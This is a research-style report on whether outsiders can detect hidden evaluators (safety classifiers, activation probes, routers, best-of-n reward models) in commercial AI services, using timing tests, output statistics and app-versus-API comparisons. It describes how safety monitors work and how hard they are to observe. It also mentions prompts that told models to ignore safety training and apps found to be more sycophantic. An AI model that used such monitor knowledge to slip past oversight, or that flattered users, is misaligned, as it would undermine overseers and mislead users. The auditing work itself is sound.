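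Anthropic's next version used far less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a single, larger classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which raised compute by half. They then added a first classifier that needs little compute and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to a second, more demanding one. In the final system, the first classifier is a probe that reads the activations Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already computed while writing.

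| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% |
| One larger classifier for prompt and answer | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5% |

If the previous generation added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system adds about 0.8%. The 0.8% is rough because the systems measured in the 2025 and 2026 papers weren't exactly the same.

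The second classifier accounts for most of that 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. By the same rule of thumb, the model needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds roughly 0.0007%. If response time rose in proportion to computation, the probe would add about 0.07 milliseconds to a ten-second answer.

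No customer could realistically measure a delay that small. Suppose response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds. For a gap of 42 milliseconds, as at Fireworks, D is about 0.27, and 250 timings of each kind reach the Stanford threshold. For a delay of 1 millisecond, D falls to about 0.007, and the auditor needs around 400,000 timings of each kind. For 0.07 milliseconds, the auditor needs about 85 million. Even these figures assume that the auditor can switch the probe off.

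The second classifier might be easier to notice. In a December 2025 trial alongside live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to it, while the whole system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. So roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges that the second classifier checked passed. Anthropic's response fields don't record a check that a request passed, so if the stream waits for the second classifier, a short pause could be the only sign of that check.

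OpenAI has confirmed that some of its checks cause pauses. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI serves two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with classifiers that read activations and can intervene while the model is writing. In its announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said that in higher-risk cases generation may pause while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that a check can make a response slower than usual.

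Here the documentation is much better evidence than the delay. A customer who has read the help page has a plausible explanation for a pause, but the pause alone could just as well come from a busy server. A failed check can produce clearer evidence, because for some organisations OpenAI may return an error with the code "cyber_policy", even partway through streaming a response.

### Looking for a switch

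To test for an evaluator as convincingly as Gu and colleagues tested for caches, an auditor would have to send the same prompt to the same model with the evaluator on and off. Developers who add their own checks can do this. *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to OpenAI's guardrails software, describes a default setting that finishes all the checks before showing any output and another that lets the answer stream sooner. A developer can time the same request under both settings, or remove the checks. Customers cannot control a provider's hidden evaluators in these ways.

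They could try to trigger a classifier by changing the prompt, for instance by asking about a dangerous pathogen instead of baker's yeast. But the model may also reason longer about the pathogen, or refuse without a classifier's involvement. Any difference in response time would be as hard to interpret as the one between GPT-4's easy and hard prompts.

OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of its help page that a user facing an additional check could retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, which didn't use this kind of check. This comes closer to letting users turn the check off, but Luna is also a faster model, so the time saved would reflect both the missing check and the change of model.

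The other test is more promising. If an account had recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems considered risky, the additional checks could run for a while on every request it sent to Sol or Terra, including harmless ones. A researcher could therefore send identical harmless prompts to the same model from a flagged account and an ordinary one, in random order, and compare the response times. Any difference should disappear when the temporary checks end. Security researchers whose legitimate work had already got their accounts flagged could run this test without sending anything risky on purpose.

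The comparison would be imperfect, because OpenAI may treat flagged accounts differently in other ways, such as limiting their access to some models. It would also detect only a check that OpenAI has already announced. An auditor couldn't make the comparison for a reward model that scores every answer for every customer, because there would be no unscored accounts to compare against.

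## Statistical tests on the answers themselves

A reward model that selects among answers changes which ones customers get, so it might be detectable from the text even when it isn't detectable from response times.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, each with some probability, so a single answer can't show whether a service runs a particular model. A tester collects many answers from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets could have come from the same probability distribution. This is a two-sample test, like the one that detected prompt caches from response times. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

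Researchers built tests of this kind to catch providers that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. This is often a quantized version, in which the provider has rounded the model's internal numbers to save memory. The tests show how much a customer can learn from text alone, though they aren't designed to detect evaluators.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Let A(P, P) be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, A(Q, Q) the average for two from the service, and A(P, Q) the average for one of each. Apart from a scaling factor, the test measures

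D = A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2A(P, Q).

If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and D should be near zero. If the averages are 12, 20 and 11 positions, D is 12 + 20 − 2 × 11 = 10. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute D, repeating the process a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a D of 10 or more, the difference is considered statistically significant.

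In their main trials, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 short passages from Wikipedia to continue and collected ten answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantized models and models that put a hidden statistical watermark in their text. It almost always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each serving one of Meta's Llama models and run by one of nine companies. Meta had published the models' weights, so a trusted copy was available. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

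A provider can easily notice a test that sends each prompt ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues send the service 100 ordinary user prompts once each, and collect 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the model. They use the local copy to score every answer by how predictable its wording is, based on how high each token ranked among the likely next tokens. If the service runs the same model, the score of its answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the 100 local scores. Over many prompts the percentiles should therefore be evenly spread, and a standard test measures how far they are from that.

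Zhu and colleagues report the test's power averaged over shares of substituted answers from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.64 for a version of Llama quantized to 4 bits per number, but only 0.05 for an 8-bit version of Google's Gemma, about the same as the false-alarm rate. For detecting hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training, the averages were 0.86 to 0.90.

This design would suit a search for best-of-n sampling if it scored answers with the reward model that the service uses. When a service picks the highest-scoring of four answers, that answer falls in the top half of the language model's ordinary answers 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so a tester with the same reward model would see percentiles bunched near the top. Zhu and colleagues instead score predictability. If the reward model gives correct answers higher scores, and correct answers are no more or less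 predictable than wrong ones, the percentiles remain evenly spread and the test does not detect the sampling.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of a model distinguished quantized versions from originals with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. The test from Gao and colleagues had some success when a quantized model wrote all the answers, but when it wrote only 20% of them, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. A selector that acts on one request in fifty would produce a much weaker signal.

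### Estimating how much traffic goes elsewhere

Two methods from 2026 cope better with partial substitution. IRIS, from Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at randomness, and each is bad in its own way. A classifier trained on answers from known models marks those that look unusual for the advertised one. Let a be the share of the advertised model's own answers that it marks, q the share of the substitute's answers, and f the share of the service's answers. If the service sends a fraction ε of requests to the substitute, then f = (1 − ε)a + εq, which gives

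ε = (f − a)/(q − a).

Suppose the classifier marks 2% of the advertised model's answers and 80% of the substitute's. If it marks 25.4% of the service's answers, the service is diverting 30% of requests to the substitute.

Zhang and colleagues built artificial mixtures from the answers of 17 commercial and open models. With 80 queries, IRIS detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time among the four fifths of model pairs that were easiest to tell apart. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unmixed services. When it had samples from the substitute, its estimates of ε were off by about 0.04.

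Outsiders want to know how often OpenAI's router picks each model, and an estimate of ε is close to that. But the formula assumes that the service diverts requests regardless of their content. A router that routes by content might send every request for random digits to the fast model, and the estimate would then describe only those requests.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, uses facts near the limit of what a model can recall. The auditor asks the official API for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that it answers the same way every time, even if wrongly. Another model is unlikely to repeat the same mistakes. The auditor then asks a reseller these questions and counts the mismatches, allowing for the few that the official API produces when asked again.

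KBF detected all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues tried among 16 models, and raised no false alarms when they tested each model against itself. They also tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of them for Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official answers changed 1.3% of the time when questions were repeated, while one reseller's answers differed from the official ones 43.8% of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

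KBF is also unaffected by many harmless differences between services. Fang and colleagues varied the instructions, temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and retrieved documents used with five models. In 30 comparisons of a model with itself, the test from Gao and colleagues raised 29 false alarms, IRIS six and KBF none. The exact numbers deserve some caution because Fang and colleagues developed KBF and were testing it against rival methods.

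KBF is reliable because it keeps questions on which the model gives the same answer every time. This also means it can barely detect selection, since eight attempts would produce eight copies of the same answer and a selector would have no alternatives to choose from. Zhang and colleagues treat changes in sampling settings or reasoning effort as outside IRIS's scope. Both methods identify the model well but mostly do not cover the rest of the serving stack.

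### Recovering hidden sampling settings

Work from 2023 on sampling settings is the closest precedent for detecting a hidden step that runs after the model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate decoding step picks one. Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p.

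Both rules make some tokens impossible, and a tester can notice which ones are missing. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used prompts with many roughly equally likely answers, such as a request for a random adverb, and counted the different words that came back. For four open models with k set between 1 and 500, their estimates of k were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average.

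When asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT only ever gave 14 of the 20 numbers. Four prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but these couldn't be checked because OpenAI hadn't published the setting.

The same gap could have other causes. Ippolito and colleagues note that if a service sends requests at random to several models, each of which always gives its most likely token, the result can look like top-k sampling. An evaluator could also leave a gap. Suppose a model rolls the die fairly, but the service has it roll four times and returns the roll scored highest by an evaluator with a fixed preference among the numbers. On average, about 14 different numbers would appear in 115 requests, which is how many Ippolito and colleagues sent for one of their estimates of p.

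There is no evidence that ChatGPT worked this way at the time. A tester who knew that the model rolled fairly could also tell the two explanations apart, because selection would return the favourite number about 19% of the time, while top-p sampling would return all the numbers it kept equally often. A tester who didn't know the model's own probabilities couldn't rule out that an uneven result came from the model itself.

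In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) recovered the decoding method and its settings for four versions of GPT-3, at costs between $0.80 and $40. But they assumed that the attacker could obtain the model's probabilities before the decoding step, and they tested decoding steps they had added themselves rather than those in a company's deployed product.

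### The missing reference

A tester can download the weights of an open model such as Llama and run them without any evaluator. But nobody outside the company has the answers that a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would give without one.

KBF works on closed models because it uses the developer's official API as its reference, which is enough to catch a dishonest reseller. But if the developer runs a reward model on every request, the official answers have already been through it. An honest reseller's answers will match them, so the audit will correctly find no difference.

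Gao and colleagues suggest using the same API at an earlier date as another reference. If a company added a selector on Tuesday, Tuesday's answers could be compared with Monday's. The test might well detect a change, but the cause could also be that the company retrained the model, altered its hidden instructions or quantized it that day.

Even with a perfect reference, detecting a difference doesn't identify its cause. When Zhu and colleagues ran the test from Gao and colleagues on a copy of Mistral on Hugging Face's service, it flagged the copy in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

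Perplexity's copies of Llama failed every test that Gao and colleagues ran, and their answers varied less than the original model's. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year three times, while the original gave different details. Best-of-n sampling would make answers less varied, but so would a lower temperature than the tester had requested, which is a simpler explanation.

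Harmless differences are also common. Zhang and colleagues compared providers serving the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to quantization and differences in low-level software. Fang and colleagues found that resellers' cheaper tiers for Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of seven platforms, compared with one of seven for the more expensive tiers. One would expect this pattern if resellers were saving money by using a cheaper model, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

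### The same answers without an evaluator

Suppose a tester somehow measured the probability of every answer a closed service might give. Even this wouldn't show whether the service ran an evaluator. The argument has four steps:

1. A model alone gives answer y with probability π(y). Best-of-n sampling changes this to n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹·π(y), where F(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this formula for the case without tied scores. The result is simply another probability distribution over answers.
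2. Training against a reward model also makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It uses a different formula, but it too reweights the original model's answers by their scores.
3. A developer can therefore train a second model to produce roughly the best-of-n distribution in a single attempt.
4. A tester sees only answers. If two services give every answer with the same probability, no test on the answers can tell them apart, however many the tester collects.

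For example, take a model that answers each question in some set correctly 60% of the time. The service samples it four times and has a perfect verifier return a correct answer if there is one. It fails only if all four attempts are wrong, so its success rate is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%.

A service with a better model can be right 97.4% of the time with one attempt and no verifier. If its answers are also worded like those of an equally accurate service that uses a verifier, a customer can't tell the two apart.

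The calculation assumes a 60% success rate on every question, not just on average. If the model were right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, best-of-four would raise its average from 60% to only 88%. But a better model could have the same success rates without best-of-four.

Developers have a good reason to train such a model, because best-of-n multiplies the computation needed for every answer. *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), describes training a model to bring its answers close to the best-of-n distribution, then repeating the process from the improved model. On Google's Gemma models, this method outperformed other methods of training on human feedback on several benchmarks.

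In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate best-of-n on controlled text generation and summarization. Their method came closer to best-of-n's performance than the other training methods they compared, but best-of-n was still the most effective. The two therefore produced different distributions of answers, and a tester with enough answers from both could probably tell them apart. A customer has answers from only one, so an imperfect imitation would look like a slightly different model.

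Selecting among candidate answers can also produce results like those of training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that soft best-of-n, where a higher score only improves a candidate's odds of being chosen, approaches the ideal distribution of a standard training objective as the number of candidates grows. That objective rewards high scores but penalizes moving far from the original model. If a customer sees answers with that distribution, either method could have produced them.

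### When a tester could tell the difference

Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't help distinguish the service with the verifier from the one with the better model. Each request to either service has an independent 97.4% chance of a correct answer, so 100 requests to either would give about 97 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

A public reward model with known weaknesses would provide more evidence. Suppose it gives its highest score to a kind of wrong answer that the language model produces once in a thousand attempts. Best-of-16 would then return about eight such answers in 500 requests, compared with the 0.5 expected from the language model alone. The excess would suggest that the reward model had influenced the answers, but training the language model against that reward model could have had the same effect.

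The tester could then try prompts unlike anything the developer is likely to have trained on. A reward model that runs on every request applies its odd preferences to these prompts too, while a model that was only trained with it may carry them over only partly. If the service's answers matched the reward model's preferences on many such prompts, that would be fairly good evidence of selection at inference. But companies can keep their reward models private, and then a tester doesn't know which odd preferences to look for.

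Access to the unselected model would be more useful. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-n answers beat the model's ordinary answers at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This is because an ordinary answer compared with the n candidates has at least a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best, in which case no selector can choose a candidate that beats it.

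If a service's answers beat the model's own 90% of the time, best-of-n could explain this only with at least nine candidates. A better model could also explain it.

The model's token probabilities could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and the API reports that the model gave the correct word a probability of 60%, yet the service returns that word in 97% of requests. A model trained to imitate best-of-n would itself give the word a probability of about 97%, so the mismatch would suggest a step after the model, although a low temperature could also cause it. Naseh and colleagues did something similar with decoding settings.

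This method depends on the provider reporting the model's unaltered probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI's API reported these for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic's API didn't report any. The method also fails if the service selects among hidden chains of reasoning, because the chosen reasoning may make the visible word almost certain before the model writes it.

The clearest test would be possible if a provider let customers set n. The table shows success rates for two questions, each with only one plausible wrong answer.

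| Attempts | Majority vote, model right 60% of the time | Perfect verifier, model right 60% of the time | Majority vote, model right 40% of the time | Perfect verifier, model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 94% | 35% | 78% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 32% | 92% |
| 9 | 73% | 99.97% | 27% | 99% |

A tester who saw the success rate follow one of these curves would learn a lot about how the service chooses among its attempts. Real verifiers make mistakes, so their curves would level off sooner or even turn down. The tester would still have to assume that the setting changed only the number of attempts.

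OpenAI's pro mode comes closest to such a setting, because developers can turn it on and off for the same model. The most informative questions would be those to which the ordinary mode usually gives the same wrong answer. If pro mode got them right more often, a simple majority vote among ordinary attempts couldn't explain the improvement, but a verifier, a judge, a model that merges drafts or a single longer attempt could.

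## One model name across an API, an app and other companies' products

If a tester ran that experiment through OpenAI's API and found good evidence of a verifier in pro mode, they still couldn't conclude that ChatGPT uses one, even if the model has the same name there. A company can put different components around the same model depending on whether people reach it through a consumer app, the developer's API, or a cloud company that resells access.

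When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT had the router and a setting for parallel test-time compute. In the API, OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning model and two smaller versions of it. A developer who chose the reasoning model got it even for a simple question like the capital of Peru, which ChatGPT's router would probably have sent to the fast model. Developers who tested the reasoning model's accuracy through the API were therefore testing a model that wrote only some of ChatGPT's answers.

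What happens after a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 depends on where the model is used. Anthropic's apps switch to another model automatically, and its API offers the switch as an option. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the customer's own program has to send the conversation to another model. Amazon's page *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a discount for this. Customers who opt in can get a one-time token with the refusal. If they resend the identical conversation within five minutes, they don't pay again to cache the part that Fable 5 had already cached.

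| Model and surface | What happens to a request | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT, at launch | A router picks the fast or the reasoning model, unless the user chooses one | The answer, but not the router's score |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API, at launch | The model the developer named answers | The developer already knows which model it asked for |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | After a block, another model answers by default | A notice and the name of the model that answered |
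| Fable 5 in Anthropic's API | After a block, the API returns a refusal, or another model answers if the developer chose that | The refusal, or a record of both attempts |
| Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | After a block, the customer's program gets a refusal and can try another model | The refusal, usually with a category |

Even within one app, the response can depend on a user's settings. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, people who use the later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can turn off automatic switching in the apps, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Two people could send the same message from the same app, and one would get an answer from a weaker model while the other got no answer.

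### How a refusal becomes a failed task

These differences can distort test results. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, treats a refusal as an ordinary output by default, according to the *Fallbacks* page of its documentation. The task then typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed.

Anthropic's launch results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how much fallback could affect a score. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over 20.9% of the attempts. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on those at its overall rate of 82.7%, they contributed about 17.3 points to Fable 5's score. A tester who ran the same model and classifiers without fallback, and scored refusals as zero, would then get about 67%, which would make Fable 5 look much worse than the older Opus 4.8.

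A tester could get the lower figure just by changing suppliers. Inspect has a setting that requests a fallback from Anthropic's API, but it ignores the setting on Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. It prints a warning that is easy to miss during a long run.

A tester has to record the surface, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of refusals and fallbacks to make a result interpretable. Inspect's logs include both model names and the number of fallbacks for each task. They also include answers that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model. The tester should also record the retry settings, because two testers could count different numbers of failed tasks with the same classifier if their settings differ. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused request three times by default, and another doesn't retry at all.

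UK AISI writes in Inspect's documentation that after a successful fallback the API doesn't report why the first model refused, but Anthropic's developer guide describes a marker that contains the refusal category. A tester could check which is correct by saving the raw responses.

### The same prompts in an app and an API

Several groups have sent identical prompts to chat apps and to the matching APIs. In the most careful comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They asked each question five times in the app and five times through the API, using a fresh browser session for each app request. They sent the app and API requests within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to affect only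 one of them.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps. Repeated answers to the same question matched in being right or wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the apps. Some gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. In a few cases the app did better. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, did about 2.5 points better in ChatGPT on BBQ, a test of social bias.

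An evaluator is only one of many possible causes. The table is based on Wang and colleagues' list of the stages a request passes through.

| Possible cause of a gap | What the Stanford team could do about it | Would it be an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (hidden instructions that the app adds) | Add publicly circulated versions to API requests | No |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Vary them in the API | No |
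| Tools such as web search | Turn them off, or ask Gemini not to search | No |
| Memory and earlier chats | Turn memory off and start each chat afresh | No |
| Routing | Keep the subscription the same and rotate accounts | Yes, if the router scores the request |
| Filtering or selecting answers | Nothing, because they couldn't observe it | Yes |
| A different version of the model | Match the names as closely as possible | No |

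Wang and colleagues tested the first two causes. When they added the circulated system prompts to API requests, the API's answers became nearly as inconsistent as the apps'. The average accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The real system prompts could explain more of the gap, because the circulated ones may be incomplete or out of date. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight trials.

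Routing, filtering, selection and different model versions remain among the plausible explanations, and the Stanford team couldn't distinguish between them. For example, accuracy and consistency both fell on WinoGrande, which could have happened because ChatGPT sent some of the questions to a weaker model or because it used a different version of GPT-5.4.

On average, the apps' answers were neither more accurate nor more consistent than the API's. This is weak evidence against the apps alone using a good verifier to choose among several answers, since that should have improved accuracy and consistency. But the apps could have used a selector trained on what users like, which could lower accuracy, or some other difference could have cancelled out a good verifier's benefit. Comparing an app with an API also can't rule out a reward model that runs on both, because it might leave no gap.

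Tools such as web search can also change the result. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked logged-out ChatGPT and the API 401 questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety, three times each, with web search on and off. Both used GPT-5.3 Instant. Accuracy differed by only two or three points between ChatGPT and the API, while turning on search lowered it by up to eight. On one benchmark, search also reversed which of the two did better. An auditor who left search on in ChatGPT but not in the API could easily mistake the effect of search for that of a hidden component.

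System prompts are a more likely explanation for differences in flattery, since companies often tell their apps to be warm and supportive. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, with odds ratios of up to 7.56, enough to raise a rate of 50% to 88%.

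In one of their tests, Klem and Peters told each conflict from both sides and counted how often a model cleared both people of blame. DeepSeek did this for 43% of conflicts in its app and 82.3% through its API, the reverse of the general pattern. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cleared both people about 56% of the time in the app and 27% through the API. We therefore can't assume that a model is always more flattering in an app than through an API, and we can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

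### Where an evaluator is a more likely cause

Safety behaviour is a better place to look for evaluators, because companies are known to use classifiers and routers for it. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through the app and once through the API (*Dual Standards*, 2026). GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 18% of each model's app answers as moderated, compared with 13% of the API answers for GPT-5 and 9% for Gemini.

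With only 100 statements per model, the gap for ChatGPT amounts to five answers. The judges also disagreed a lot about moderation. Pairs of judges, including the human ones, scored between 0.04 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A separate classifier that the team trained labelled 82% of app answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. The apps did seem more cautious, but the size of the difference depends heavily on who is judging.

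ChatGPT was already using its safety router by then, so a different model may have written some of its answers. The researchers put a short instruction in the system prompt when they used the API but at the start of the user's message in the app, which could also have changed the answers. There was a clearer sign of a gate when they tried to use Gemini as another judge, because Google's API blocked every request to assess moderation, citing safety reasons.

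In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues found a larger difference in 20-turn conversations with simulated users. ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. For GPT-5, the differences in behaviour were much smaller, and the model behaved worse overall in the app. OpenAI's safety routing could explain part of the GPT-4o gap if it was active during those conversations. So could a newer version of GPT-4o or a different system prompt in the app.

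A result can also become outdated on one surface but not the other. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Within three months the web score had dropped almost to zero, while the API score stayed at about 75 and the model's name stayed the same. Something must have changed on the web surface, and a new filter, system prompt or model version could each explain the drop.

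### Evaluators that application builders add

Companies that build products on these APIs can add their own evaluators. A law firm might buy a contract-checking tool whose maker uses Claude through the API. Claude could draft three answers, and the maker could score them with a small reward model on its own servers and show only the best one. Anthropic would receive three similar requests but wouldn't see the scoring, and the law firm would see one answer. Testing Claude's API wouldn't reveal the reward model.

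Sometimes the user also doesn't know which model a product uses. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* tested four chatbots on patients' questions in May 2026. Microsoft Copilot's "Smart" mode didn't disclose its model, so the paper could attribute those answers only to that mode on the date of testing.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of how builders check their systems. It covers agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The survey received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. For the question on evaluation, respondents could choose multiple methods that were "currently integrated into your system" and that gave them confidence that its output was consistently good.

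| Method | Share of the 31 deployed systems with an answer |
|---|---|
| Checks by people | 74% |
| Model-based evaluation, including judges | 52% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% |

This doesn't show that half of deployed agents use a judge before they answer. An engineer could tick the box for a judge that evaluates answers at inference and blocks bad ones, but also for one that grades logged conversations overnight or one that runs only on test questions before a release.

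It is also unclear how many of the 52% used a judge, because Pan and colleagues apply the figure both to judges and to model-based evaluation in general. In the questionnaire, the model-based group also included majority votes among several answers and automated attempts to make the system fail.

The sample is also small. Even a random sample of 31 would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points either way on the 52% figure. Pan and colleagues recruited through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and they put the question in an optional second part of the survey, so the sample wasn't random. They advise against reading their findings as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

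Their interviews with 20 teams are more informative about live use. Teams with a judge had it score its confidence in each response. Low-confidence cases went to an expert, along with a random sample of the rest as an ongoing check. One of these teams had built an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. The judge acts as a gate if the expert sees low-confidence responses before anyone uses them.

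Three other teams more clearly checked output before it took effect. Their agents could change software or other systems, but worked in an isolated environment, and the changes had to pass rule-based checks before reaching the real system. So builders do run evaluators on live output, although 20 interviews can't show how often. The added delay would seldom prevent it, since 66% of surveyed teams could accept a wait of minutes or longer.

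Other research on builders also doesn't show which evaluators services run when they answer. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate products built on language models, found that they wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on human judgement. LangChain, a vendor of software for building agents, surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024, but Pan and colleagues describe that survey as covering motivations and challenges, not engineering details.

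A judge can run on live traffic without affecting any answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of data from several business agents. Its judges measured the agents' performance, such as whether they completed their tasks, and people repeatedly checked the judges' labels.

For one agent, the judge marked only 53.8% of the completed tasks as completed, and 66.7% of the tasks it marked as completed really were. A team can still use such a judge to track performance if it knows the error rates and corrects for them. But if the team released only work that this judge marked as completed, it would hold back nearly half of the successful results, and a third of what it released would be failures.

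## Disclosure rules, audits and the records that could answer the question

A company's own records could show much of what outside tests can't, but someone first has to decide what counts as an evaluator. For example, a chat service might receive 1,000 requests. A safety classifier reads all of them. A router scores 300, because those users left the choice of model on automatic. For 10 requests, the service writes sixteen answers and a reward model picks one. The company could truthfully publish that it uses an evaluator on 100% of requests if it counts safety classifiers, 30% if it counts only routers, or 1% if it counts only reward models that choose between answers.

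The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and each of the sixteen attempts takes 5,000, since people tend to save such modes for hard problems. The 10 best-of-16 requests then use 800,000 of the 1,295,000 tokens the service generates, or 62%. They account for only 9% of the tokens customers receive, because the service discards fifteen of every sixteen attempts. If the 1,000 requests came from 100 people, the reward model may have affected the answers of anywhere from one to ten people.

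A usable figure must specify the type of evaluator, its use (selecting, gating or routing), the unit counted, the product and the period. An example would be "In October 2026, a reward model chose among complete answers for 1% of requests to the consumer app." The period matters because companies change these systems quickly. In 2025, OpenAI changed which model ChatGPT used for distressed users six days after people noticed it was switching models. The figure must also make clear whether it counts checks or changed answers, because a classifier that reads 1,000 requests may block only one.

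### What the rules ask for

Nobody has to publish a figure like this, though some rules could reveal parts of it. The European Union comes closest. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of the three measures in its transparency chapter has signatories fill in a form about each model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form covers licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets, among other things. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

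The completed *Model Documentation Form* isn't public. Companies give some items to downstream providers, the businesses that build the model into their own products. The EU's AI Office and national authorities get their items only after the AI Office asks, and each request has to state its legal basis and purpose. So an official who didn't yet know that a reward model existed would need some reason to ask about it.

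The most promising item is in Annex XI of the AI Act. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, it requires a description of how software components "build or feed into each other", where applicable. A thorough description would mention a router, a selector and a classifier. But a company could read "where applicable" narrowly and describe only the model, and even a thorough description wouldn't have to include how often each component runs.

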